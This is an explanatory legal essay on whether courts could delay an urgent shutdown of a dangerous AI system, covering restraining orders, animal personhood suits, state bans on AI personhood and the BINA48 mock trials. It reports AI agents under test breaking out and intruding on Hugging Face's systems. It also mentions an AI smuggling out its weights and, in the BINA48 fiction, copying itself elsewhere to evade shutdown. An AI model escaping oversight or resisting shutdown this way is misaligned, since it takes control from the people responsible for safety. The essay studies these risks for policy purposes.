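# Whether courts could meaningfully delay an urgent shutdown of a dangerous AI system

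## How a lawsuit could interrupt a shutdown

A shutdown stops an AI model from running, or cuts off people's and other programs' access to it. Developers do this routinely when they retire an old model. A shutdown is urgent when someone with control over the system believes it is doing serious harm, or soon will, and wants it off at once. A lawsuit could interrupt the shutdown. The plaintiff might be a customer whose business depends on the model, a developer contesting a government order, or a person asking a court to recognize legal rights for the AI system, as lawyers have asked courts to do for animals and rivers.

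A US government order has already led a developer to withdraw AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt dangerous technology, describes how on June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. The directive did not need a judge's approval, and Anthropic complied, although it disputed the government's grounds. Because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1.

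### Who can switch a system off

Control over a running system is usually split between the developer, which trained the model, and whoever operates the computers, which may be a cloud firm or the owner of a data centre. A government can order either to act. Control is split further with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks through other software, because an agent's model and the program that drives it often run on different firms' machines. Perez lists six places to halt an agent, but none gives a complete stop.

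| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | What the halt can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's links to tools and services | The business using the agent | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | That business or a cloud operator | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
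| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program continues with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Messages and payments that have already gone out |

A court order that ties one firm's hands could therefore keep part of a system alive while leaving other firms free to act.

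Perez also examined who has stopped AI systems. Two language models from rival companies coded 1,213 incidents from a public database of reported AI harms, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules fixed beforehand. In 972 of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies stopped it 76 times, government agencies 58, courts 41, infrastructure providers such as cloud firms 34 and automatic cut-offs 32. The database probably misses quiet, successful shutdowns. Judges can order a shutdown as well as obstruct one. In September 2026, Florida sought an injunction against OpenAI's model development (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

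No American law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running model. The June directive was an export control, and Anthropic carried out the shutdown itself. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security that power, but Congress has not passed it. For now, a government depends heavily on the developer to shut a model down, and the developer is also the obvious party to sue to keep the model running.

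It may not always be possible to shut down a dangerous AI system. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, regard shutting down a system that runs only in data centres as relatively straightforward. They think that tracking down every copy could be "effectively impossible" once the system has spread to personal computers or networks of hijacked machines. Legal delay would do the most damage before the system spreads, while shutting it down is still easy.

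### Shutdown and deletion

A trained model consists of numbers called weights. These remain in storage after a shutdown, and whoever holds them can start the model again. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the older model after a public outcry. Deleting the weights makes a restart impossible. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired that model on January 5, 2026, with the commitment in force.

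A judge who concludes that a shutdown was wrong can order the developer to restart the model, but no order can restore the weights once every copy is gone. An order that forbids deletion but leaves the model switched off interferes much less with safety than an order to keep the model running.

Preserving a model's weights still interferes a little with a shutdown. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines a model already on the market that turns out to have extreme abilities in, say, building biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because a thief could take them, or the AI or a related model could smuggle them out. A reader of the essay suggested a compromise in which the weights would be stored offline in a high-security facility, with a date set for permanent deletion. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers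 to keep the weights whenever the government orders a stop.

American regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission told Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to destroy the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. As Perez points out, an outsider cannot easily confirm that every copy of a model is gone, so the Commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement.

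### The stages of a suit

A suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint stating the legal claim and what the plaintiff wants the court to do. Filing alone ordinarily doesn't stop the defendant from carrying on. A plaintiff who fears damage before the verdict has to ask for an interim order, which a court makes before final judgment. The legal publication Lawfare explains the reason for such orders with the example of a neighbour who plans to cut down a rare old tree on someone else's land, because money paid afterwards cannot replace the tree. Courts in many countries have the same power, and some call these orders "interim measures", according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the US federal courts.

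American federal courts can issue two kinds of interim order, usually in sequence. The first is a temporary restraining order, or TRO, which Executive Functions' *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0* likens to an emergency brake. The judge typically grants or refuses it based on the first papers filed in the case, without a hearing. The second is a preliminary injunction, which normally follows a hearing with some evidence and often lasts until the case ends.

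Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs both temporary restraining orders (TROs) and preliminary injunctions (reprinted in Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). A judge may issue a TRO without notice to the other side only if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can answer. The plaintiff's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts made to give notice and why the court should not require it. The order must state the date and hour it was issued. It lasts at most 14 days, and the judge may extend it once, for good cause, for the same period. Any longer extension requires the restrained party's consent. Read literally, the rule means a developer that objects throughout could be bound for up to 28 days by an order issued without notice.

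The developer does not have to wait that long. It can ask the court to dissolve or change the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows, and the court must decide "as promptly as justice requires", which sets no fixed deadline. The court must also hold the preliminary injunction hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of nearly all its other business. If the plaintiff does not pursue the request at that hearing, the court must dissolve the TRO.

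A judge can grant a preliminary injunction only after notice to the other side. According to Justia's summary of *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court's leading decision on the subject, the judge weighs whether the plaintiff is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would bear the greater hardship, and what the public interest requires. Rule 65 sets no expiry date for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff usually has to pledge money to cover the defendant's potential losses, and the defendant can appeal.

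Final judgment comes after trial, or earlier if the judge can decide the case on the law or the written evidence. A plaintiff who wins may receive a permanent injunction. Rule 65 lets a judge bring the trial forward and combine it with the preliminary injunction hearing, which can shorten the case considerably. The losing side may then appeal, and a higher court can suspend, or "stay", the order under review.

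An injunction binds only the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and others who act in concert with them, and only if they have actual notice of it. A cloud operator that helped a developer evade an order would risk being held in contempt, but an operator that cut the power for its own reasons, or a government agency using its own authority, probably would not.

### Three clocks

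The danger clock, which measures how fast the harm grows, varies enormously. In one of Perez's scenarios, a trading agent sells off its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. In an actual case from July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Detection takes time before any lawyer is involved. Perez considers courts "least equipped of all" against a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

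A court can realistically issue or lift a temporary order within days. On July 29, 2026, three days before a Minnesota law against apps that make fake nude images was due to take effect, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge to block it. The judge refused before it took effect. Techdirt reported that the judge relied mainly on xAI's having waited nearly three months after the law was signed to ask. A plaintiff who learned of a shutdown only an hour beforehand would have a better excuse for filing late.

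A final decision takes far longer. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* gives a median of 15.6 months from filing to conclusion for the federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 30, 2025. Only 1,462 of those 355,243 cases ended at trial, and they took a median of 30.7 months. Even the quickest courts need more than a year to reach a civil trial. *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them* (Tata, 2026) puts the median time in 2025 at 16.4 months in the Southern District of Florida and 17.9 months in the Eastern District of Virginia.

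A dispute between LinkedIn and a data company called hiQ shows that an interim court order can protect a company for years before it loses the case. LinkedIn blocked hiQ from automatically collecting information on its site. hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, and an appeals court upheld it twice. More than five years after the dispute began, as Perez recounts, the trial court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on such collection, and hiQ accepted a permanent injunction against itself. The case is weak evidence of how a judge would treat an urgent shutdown, because nobody's safety depended on the block.

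A delay is meaningful if it changes the harm done, which depends on what the system is doing during the delay and not just on how long the order lasts. A two-week order may make no difference if the model is idle on a guarded server while the parties argue over deletion, but even two hours may matter a great deal if the system is copying itself to computers that its developer does not control.

### What a plaintiff can attack

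Some suits would ask a judge to stop a developer that has decided to shut down its own AI system. The plaintiff might be a customer with a contract or someone claiming to speak for the AI. The developer can usually shut the system down before anyone files, and the plaintiff then has to ask for an order to turn it back on, which is a more ambitious request.

Other suits would challenge a government order, and the most likely plaintiff is the developer. In a similar dispute in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months and a federal judge blocked the moratorium. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding, reasoning that the injunction had covered only the first moratorium.

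The threat of a lawsuit can also cause delay. A developer that expects its customers to sue might wait for legal advice or stronger evidence before acting, or might only restrict the model when it should shut it down. Rule 65's time limits do not apply to this hesitation, and outsiders would find it hard to measure because it leaves no court record.

People tend to take one of three positions on this question. Some think suits against a shutdown, especially those brought in the name of an AI system, are too slow and too weak to matter. Others think a temporary order is enough to cause harmful delay, even if the plaintiff eventually loses. A third group thinks court review guards against mistaken or abusive shutdowns, and that this protection is worth some delay.

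## The view that personhood suits are too slow and too weak to matter

A personhood suit asks a court to treat a nonhuman, such as an animal, a river or an AI system, as a holder of legal rights. Anyone who wanted to stop a shutdown for the AI's own sake would probably have to bring one, because American law gives an AI no interests of its own for a judge to protect. Sceptics doubt that such a suit could delay an urgent shutdown. American judges have repeatedly rejected such suits on behalf of animals, the cases have taken years, and a developer can switch off a model before a lawyer can draft a complaint.

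Some legal persons are not human, such as corporations, ships and cities. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes the dominant theory, under which a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. On that theory, an AI could become a legal person as soon as a court or legislature decided to make it one. No court or legislature has done so, unless one counts Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia.

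A suit in an AI's name would have to overcome several obstacles before the developer shuts the system down. Whoever files it needs standing, which means a legally recognised injury of their own or authority to act for the one injured. The judge must accept, at least provisionally, that the AI can hold rights, and must identify a right that the shutdown would violate. The judge would then weigh the AI's interest against the public's interest in ending the danger. A plaintiff who fails at any of these points gets no order.

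### The animal cases

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, brought all six American cases below. It relied on habeas corpus, a court procedure for testing whether someone is unlawfully detained, and asked judges to send the animals to sanctuaries. An Argentine animal-rights group brought the case in the last row.

| Animals | Filed | Ruling | Time taken | Result |
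|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy, a chimpanzee in New York | December 2013 | May 2018 | 4 years 5 months | Lost two petitions; New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal |
| Kiko, a chimpanzee in New York | December 2013 | May 2018 | 4 years 5 months | Lost two petitions; same final ruling as Tommy |
| Hercules and Leo, chimpanzees at a New York state university | December 2013 | July 2015 | 1 year 7 months | Lost two petitions, the second after a full hearing |
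| Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo | October 2018 | June 2022 | 3 years 8 months | Lost 5-2 in New York's highest court |
| Five elephants at a Colorado zoo | June 2023 | January 2025 | 1 year 7 months | Lost in the state supreme court |
| Seven chimpanzees at a Michigan zoo | December 2023 | October 2025 | 1 year 10 months | Lost in the state appeals court |
| Cecilia, a chimpanzee in Argentina | 2015 | November 2016 | At least 10 months | Won; moved to a sanctuary in Brazil in April 2017 |

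Even the shortest American personhood case took longer than the median federal civil case, although that median excludes appeals. Cecilia's lawyers won, but she waited at least ten months for the ruling and another five to be moved.

The judges refused for different reasons, some of which would hurt an AI's case more than others. In Tommy's case, a New York appeals court held in 2014 that chimpanzees cannot have legal rights because they cannot bear legal duties. An AI might do better on that test. Lawrence Solum, a legal scholar interviewed in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026), said the law could recognize AI systems as "limited-purpose legal persons" able to sue, be sued and own shares.

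The court that heard Kiko's appeal objected that his lawyers wanted him moved to a better place, not freed, and that habeas corpus is for ending a detention. This objection would be a serious problem for an AI facing shutdown. Its lawyers would want the developer to keep running it, on the developer's own computers and at the developer's expense, which is close to the opposite of what habeas corpus provides.

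The most recent rulings use the simplest reasoning. New York's highest court held in the case of Happy, an elephant, that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. Colorado's supreme court held that the state's habeas law covers only persons and that elephants are not persons. Under either ruling's reasoning, a court would reject an AI's habeas claim without asking whether the AI is conscious or intelligent.

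Plaintiffs have fared no better outside habeas corpus. In 2004 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit brought in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. It accepted that Congress could let animals sue but found that Congress had not done so. In 2022 an Oregon appeals court rejected a suit brought in the name of a neglected horse called Justice. American courts often say that legislatures should decide such requests, according to Liebman, who thinks judges should decide them themselves.

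The first judges to see the petitions for Tommy, Kiko, and Hercules and Leo refused them within days. The rest of the time shown in the table went on appeals and fresh petitions by the losing side, while the animals' keepers carried on much as before. A defendant can tolerate such a suit for years. A developer would be affected mainly by what a judge forbids while the case is open. In most of these cases judges forbade nothing, but in Happy's case a judge temporarily barred the zoo from moving her.

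Some judges have also come closer to accepting personhood claims than the outcomes suggest. The trial judge in Happy's case ruled against her but called her "an intelligent, autonomous being" who might be entitled to liberty, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project (2026), which represented her. Rowan Wilson, one of the two dissenters in New York's highest court, is now the state's chief judge. Happy was still at the zoo when she died in May 2026, nearly four years after she lost.

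A suit over an AI shutdown could do harm even if it moved as slowly as these cases did. Delay worked against the animals' lawyers, who wanted to change where their clients lived, but it would help a plaintiff who wants a model left on, provided a judge granted an interim order blocking the shutdown at the start. The time a case takes to reach a final ruling is not evidence of how readily a judge would grant such an order.

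There are also few cases. The Nonhuman Rights Project brought all six of the American ones in the table, mostly with the same legal argument, and none of the animals' keepers was trying to deal with an emergency. The cases are good evidence that an American judge will not declare an AI a person any time soon, but much weaker evidence of how a judge would treat an emergency request.

### Brunell v. OpenAI

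A Vermont case bears more directly on emergency requests. On March 4, 2026, Seth Brunell, a ChatGPT user representing himself, asked a state court for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its language model. He claimed to have identified four entities in the software, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and said the planned changes would harm or destroy them. He wanted the order issued before OpenAI could respond.

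Judge Daniel Richardson refused the request in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), signing the Vermont Superior Court's ruling at 6:09 pm on the day Brunell filed. In his view, the request skipped "several ontological and legal steps". Brunell had assumed that the entities were autonomous and had free will, that their rights outranked OpenAI's right to control its own software, that they could appoint him, and that the law allowed him to act for them.

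The judge did not need to decide any of those questions, because Brunell had no legal relationship with the entities, and a plaintiff generally cannot bring a claim that belongs to someone else. Brunell was also not a licensed attorney, so he could not have represented the entities in court even if they could have hired him.

Brunell's own losses did not justify an emergency order either. He said the changes would disrupt a stream of income, but the judge pointed out that OpenAI could compensate him with money later, so the harm was not irreparable.

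Vermont's rule on temporary restraining orders is a further obstacle for anyone in Brunell's position, because the plaintiff must show immediate and irreparable injury "to the applicant". A human user who applies cannot rely on the destruction of an AI, since that is not the user's own injury. If the AI is named as the applicant, the judge first has to accept that an AI can apply. The plaintiff therefore has to win much of the personhood argument on the first day, with whatever evidence is available, before the judge can even consider the harm to the AI.

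Judge Richardson still wrote that Brunell's claims required at least a preliminary hearing, and he promised to schedule one once Brunell had formally delivered the court papers to OpenAI. In the meantime, OpenAI was free to make its changes. Nobody seems to have reported whether Brunell delivered the papers or whether the hearing took place.

This case supports the sceptics, since a judge dealt with an emergency request on behalf of AI entities within hours and imposed no restriction. But it is a single trial judge's ruling on papers written by someone with no legal training. An experienced lawyer would probably have looked for a plaintiff with a stronger injury of their own, such as a patient whose care depended on the model, and might not have argued personhood at all.

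A human plaintiff with a personal injury can get an order against an AI company quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. OpenAI had already suspended his account. The following week a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing on May 6 (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order protected someone's safety and only required OpenAI to keep doing what it was already doing, so it was easier to grant than an order to keep a dangerous model running would be. Still, it shows that Brunell's difficulty was his claim, not the speed of the courts.

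### State laws that deny AI personhood

Some legislatures, starting with Idaho's, have tried to settle whether AI can be a legal person before a court does. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) proposed to deny personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. That rule is now in the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), which does not change the status of existing corporations and cities.

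Utah's law is more explicit. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to an AI or recognizing it in one, and the definition of a governmental entity lists courts first. A Utah judge given Brunell's request could have cited this law to dismiss the four entities in one sentence.

Other states are following, although counts differ. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists nine states that had introduced or passed such measures by June 2026, and includes North Dakota among those with a law in force. Liebman reads the North Dakota law more carefully, noting that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".

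| State | Position | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 2022 | No personhood for AI, animals, nature or objects |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Courts and other public bodies may not recognize AI personhood |
| North Dakota | In force since 2023 | Defines "person" but does not ban AI personhood |
| Tennessee | Passed in April 2026; reportedly signed | Excludes AI from legal definitions of a person |
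| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94-2 in March 2026 | Denies AI personhood |
| Ohio | Pending | Denies AI consciousness and personhood; bars AI from owning property or managing companies |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Pending in June 2026 | Bans that share a list of 11 excluded categories with Utah's law |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | Would confirm that AI is not a person |

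Sources disagree on whether Tennessee's bill has become law. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) records votes of 26-6 in the Senate and 93-2 in the House, and another entry, *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026), reports that the governor signed the bill in April. The Regulatory Review still described it as pending in June. Ohio's bill has progressed less. *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state's lawmakers were unlikely to meet their December deadline for AI legislation. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that the Kentucky measure would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

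These legislators do not seem to have had shutdowns in mind. Most of them worry that a company will blame its software for harm the company caused. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, wants to make sure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Idaho sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told colleagues that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences", according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article on AI and embryos. Washington's bill was a response to voters in Everett, who had given legal rights to a river.

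These laws strengthen the sceptics' case, because they would make it very hard for a plaintiff to show that they are likely to win. But they apply only in the states that pass them, and they cannot override a right under federal law. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is not on The Regulatory Review's list. The laws also do not prevent a customer from suing over a contract or a developer from challenging a government order.

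Company law may offer a way around state bans on AI personhood. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the legal status of "autonomous corporations", companies that operate through AI. Such a company is already a legal person and could go to court in its own name to protect the model it depends on. Its lawyers would still have to explain why its interests outweighed the danger, but they wouldn't have to establish its right to sue. Ohio's bill would narrow this route by barring AI systems from serving as corporate officers or managers.

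The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) is trying to overturn Utah's law. In a complaint filed on January 29, 2025, it argued that the legislature had unlawfully stopped judges from even considering whether a nonhuman could be a person. The online forum post *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding “Personhood” for Nonhuman Intelligences* quotes the complaint, which relies on four provisions of the Utah constitution, including the separation of powers and a guarantee of open courts.

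Utah asked the court to dismiss the case on March 21, according to Davis, who works for the Nonhuman Rights Project. The State of Utah (2025) argued that the group had no standing and was asking judges to make policy. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) replied that it was not asking the court to make anything a person, only to restore the courts' power to consider the question. The case was still pending in June 2026, some 17 months after it began. A victory would leave Utah's judges in the same position as most American judges, who are free to recognize an AI as a person but very unlikely to do so.

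A future legislature could also repeal the bans if opinion shifted toward the view that AI systems have inner experience. The Regulatory Review's essay objects that none of the bans has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate put the odds of AI systems having inner experience of some kind within ten years at 25 to 30 percent.

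Pressure for AI personhood may also come from people who want to hold AI systems responsible. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Kaste that courts may need to separate an AI agent's actions from its user's, much as they do with an employee who breaks company rules. Liebman notes that if the law gave AI systems duties, they would probably need some rights too, perhaps including a fair hearing before punishment. So a legislature that made AI systems liable for damages could give them the access to court that no judge has been willing to grant. The sceptics seem more likely to be proved wrong this way than by a sudden victory in a case like Happy's.

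### Shutting down without warning

Sceptics also argue that a court can forbid a shutdown only if someone asks it to, and nobody can ask without knowing that a shutdown is coming. This would hold even if judges became more sympathetic. Brunell could file because he expected OpenAI to change its software. If OpenAI had made the changes overnight without telling anyone, Judge Richardson would have had nothing left to prevent.

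A plaintiff who merely fears that a developer might one day switch a model off is not in a much better position. A general suspicion does not meet the standard for an emergency order, and the developer holds the evidence that would meet it, such as an internal decision to shut the model down.

The developer also has the advantage of speed. Judge Richardson acted about as fast as anyone could expect of a court, and Brunell still waited until evening for an answer. A developer that controls its own servers can cut off access to a model much faster, and it would not be in contempt because there would be no order to disobey.

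Once the model is off, the plaintiff needs an order to restart it, and American judges generally want a stronger case for ordering someone to act than for ordering someone to hold off. The developer can argue that restarting the model would be dangerous, and few judges would be confident enough to reject that argument on the first day. If the developer has kept the model's weights, it can also argue that the harm is reversible, which undermines the claim of irreparable injury.

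This is probably the sceptics' best argument, because it does not depend on how courts view AI, but it applies only when the developer itself chooses the shutdown. When a government orders the shutdown, the developer is the first to know and can go to court before complying. The developer would also have no trouble with standing or personhood, since it is already a legal person with its own business at stake.

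Keeping a shutdown quiet is also harder when several companies are involved. If a model runs on other firms' servers, or if customers hold their own copies, the developer may have to tell them what it is doing and why. A developer that first restricts only some users to see whether that is enough also alerts everyone else that a full shutdown may follow. Neither problem arises if the developer runs the only copies and cuts off everyone at once.

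The argument is weakest when a court is already involved for another reason. Suppose a developer announces in March that it will retire a model in June, and customers obtain a preliminary injunction against the retirement. In May the developer discovers that the model is helping people build weapons. The developer can still shut the model down without telling anyone, but it is now under a court order to keep the model running. Unless the order makes an exception for emergencies, the developer must ask the judge's permission first or risk being held in contempt.

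## The view that a temporary order is enough to cause delay

A plaintiff who is almost certain to lose a case could still delay a shutdown. A judge can issue a temporary order long before deciding who is right, and that order could keep the model running in the meantime. People who worry about temporary orders can therefore accept nearly everything the sceptics say about personhood.

Interim orders favour whoever wants things to stay as they are. Refusing one may let the defendant do something irreversible to a plaintiff who later turns out to be right, while granting one may delay the defendant needlessly. If the delay would do very little harm, even a weak claim can justify an order. Suppose a judge gives the plaintiff a 5 percent chance of winning. Comparing expected losses alone, the judge should grant the order if the plaintiff would lose more than 19 times as much without it as the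 defendant would lose with it. A plaintiff facing destruction could meet that test against a defendant with no urgent reason to act, but probably not against one trying to prevent deaths.

Besides weighing expected losses, American judges usually want some reasonable prospect that the plaintiff will win. That should rule out most personhood suits, but New York courts have twice granted interim orders for animals whose cases then failed.

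### Orders that kept animals in New York

In the autumn of 2019, a judge barred the Bronx Zoo from moving Happy the elephant out of New York. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted the order because the state's courts would lose their power over the case if Happy left. The group had first asked for a preliminary injunction in December 2018, but no judge had ruled on that request by September 23, 2019. That day, Justice Alison Tuitt heard nearly five hours of argument and postponed the remaining issues until October 21.

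According to emails attached to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Proposed Temporary Restraining Order* (2019), the group's president, Steven Wise, asked the zoo's lawyers on Thursday, September 26, to agree that Happy would stay in New York at least until the next hearing. They replied late on Friday afternoon that they could not accept any limit on moving her, which made the group's request for a court order urgent. On Sunday morning the group told them it would go to court the next day, and on Monday Tuitt granted the order.

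None of these papers shows that the zoo planned to move Happy. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2019) itself said that the zoo had earlier denied any such intention. Kevin Schneider, who argued for the order, recalled that Tuitt's main question to the zoo was "what is the harm in granting this order?" and thought the zoo had no good answer. Schneider was on the winning side, but the question would have been hard to answer for a zoo that did not want to move its elephant.

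The order stayed in force after the hearing it was meant to protect. Courthouse News' *Elephant to Stay in Bronx Zoo During Fight Over Her Rights* (2019) reported that on October 21, Tuitt told the zoo to keep Happy in the state until she had ruled on the preliminary injunction. She never decided whether the group deserved one. Her decision, which the zoo's law firm, Phillips Lytle, circulated with its *Notice of Entry* (2020), dismissed the whole case on February 18, 2020 and denied the outstanding requests as moot. By then, the zoo had been under restraint for 141 days.

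Tuitt dismissed the case because she had to follow a 2014 appeal court ruling that animals are not persons, and Happy's lawyers lost every appeal. The 2014 ruling was already almost five years old when she granted the temporary order. She knew, or could have known, that the plaintiff would probably lose in front of her, but she still kept the situation unchanged while she heard the arguments.

The appeal court that made the 2014 ruling had granted an interim order for Tommy the chimpanzee after a trial judge ruled against him. Tommy's owner, Patrick Lavery, had told reporters that he had a place for him in Florida. Wise's *Attorney Affidavit in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2014) says that on May 22, 2014, Lavery's lawyer refused to promise that Tommy would stay in New York during the appeal. In its *Notice of motion for preliminary injunction* (2014), the Nonhuman Rights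 Project asked the court for an injunction with little or no bond, arguing that the order would cost Lavery nothing.

Lavery did not oppose the request. On July 9, four judges granted the injunction in a single sentence, without giving reasons, in the New York Appellate Division, Third Department's *Decision and Order on Motion* (2014). The same court ruled against Tommy about five months later, on December 4. The New York Appellate Division, Third Department's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., on Behalf of Tommy v. Lavery* (2014) lists two of those four judges on the panel that decided the appeal. They evidently saw no contradiction in protecting the case and then rejecting it.

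These two orders support the view that a plaintiff who eventually loses can still gain time. But they placed little burden on the defendants, and neither judge had to weigh a danger to the public. Lavery did not argue, and the zoo could go on doing what it had done for decades.

The orders were also meant only to stop the defendant from putting the animal beyond the court's reach. The closest equivalent for an AI system would be an order against deleting its weights. A judge can still rule on a model that is switched off but stored, so the reasoning that protected Happy and Tommy does not require a developer to keep a model running. A plaintiff who wanted the model kept running would need a further argument, such as that being switched off is itself an injury.

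### When the defendant moved first

The Nonhuman Rights Project has also failed to get such an order. On October 21, 2025, it sued over five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo and asked for a TRO to stop the zoo from sending two of them, Victoria and Zuri, to its breeding facility. Choplin (2025) told the group's supporters in *Court case update and how you can help* that Judge Alan Hertzberg denied the TRO on November 10 without giving reasons. At the hearing, the zoo's lawyers announced that the two elephants had left on October 27, six days after the suit began. The group then had to ask the judge to reverse the move rather than prevent it.

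Hertzberg gave no reasons, so nobody outside the court can tell whether the completed move decided the matter. He may have thought the case hopeless. Choplin's account is also one side's version of events, since Choplin is the group's communications director.

In Los Angeles the group had more warning but still did not file its petition in time. On April 22, 2025 the city's zoo announced that it would send its elephants Billy and Tina to Tulsa, Oklahoma. The group says it tried to file four times starting on May 16 and that the court wrongly rejected the papers. The zoo began the transfer in the early hours of May 20, and the group managed to file later that day. On June 12 the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the petition in its *Memorandum of Decision* (2025), ruling that California's habeas corpus law covers only humans.

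The threat of an injunction is not enough either. In 2015, while negotiating over the chimpanzees Hercules and Leo, the Nonhuman Rights Project warned that it would immediately seek an order like Tommy's if anyone tried to move them anywhere except an approved sanctuary (*Notice of Appeal Filed in Hercules and Leo Case*, 2015). Their owner, a research centre in Louisiana, later took them back to its own facility anyway, according to the group's *Hercules and Leo's story*.

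One organization brought all these cases, and there are far too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that timing matters a great deal. The organization got its orders when a move was still only a possibility and the other side had refused to rule it out. In Pittsburgh and Los Angeles, the zoos acted before any judge had forbidden it. A developer that switches off a model without warning would be in the zoos' position, while one that spends weeks debating the shutdown with its customers would be in Lavery's.

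### The BINA48 mock trials

On September 16, 2003, lawyers held a mock trial of an AI version of this dispute at an International Bar Association conference in San Francisco. *Plaintiff's Brief* (Rothblatt and Fonseca-Klein, 2006) describes the fictional case. Exabit Corporation plans to disconnect BINA48, a computer that answers its customers' telephone calls, and change its personality. BINA48 emails several attorneys for help and offers to pay them with more than $10,000 it has earned by answering questions online.

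BINA48's side accused Exabit of battery, infliction of emotional distress and cruelty to animals, and asked for a preliminary injunction. It argued that a delay would not really harm the company, since the computer was still doing its job. The same argument had great force in Happy's case 16 years later.

The audience acted as the jury and voted for the injunction, but Joseph McMenamin, the lawyer playing the judge, overruled them. According to a transcript in Rothblatt and Fonseca-Klein (2006), he doubted that a court could give a computer standing when no legislature had done so. He then suspended his ruling so that BINA48's lawyers could appeal. The Law Gazette reported that this would prevent Exabit from turning the computer off in the meantime.

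A real judge could not help the plaintiff by suspending a refusal, because there would still be no order for the defendant to obey. The judge would have to issue a separate injunction to last until the appeal was over. The New York appeal court did this for Tommy, so McMenamin's result was still realistic.

Rothblatt and Fonseca-Klein wrote a sequel for a second mock trial, held in Florida on December 10, 2005. In it, BINA48 loses its appeals in California and learns from internet phone calls that Exabit is about to shut it down. It transfers itself to a second Exabit computer in Florida, displacing the standby software there, and sues again in a federal court in Florida. The writers needed the move to explain why a new court could hear the case. Anyone responsible for safety would see the move as an escape, made possible by the delay the first lawsuit caused.

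Martine Rothblatt argued for the computer, BINA48, and Susan Fonseca-Klein for Exabit, before judges David Silverman and Anthony Dutton. Silverman would have denied BINA48 standing until voters had changed their minds about machine consciousness and the law had followed. Dutton would have granted the injunction because he could not rule out that BINA48 was a conscious person. The session ended with the petition denied and a recommendation that a higher court settle the question.

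Dutton attached an exception to his injunction. Exabit could return to court with evidence that BINA48 was breaking the law or deliberately harming the company's business, and ask to switch it off temporarily, at a time the parties would negotiate.

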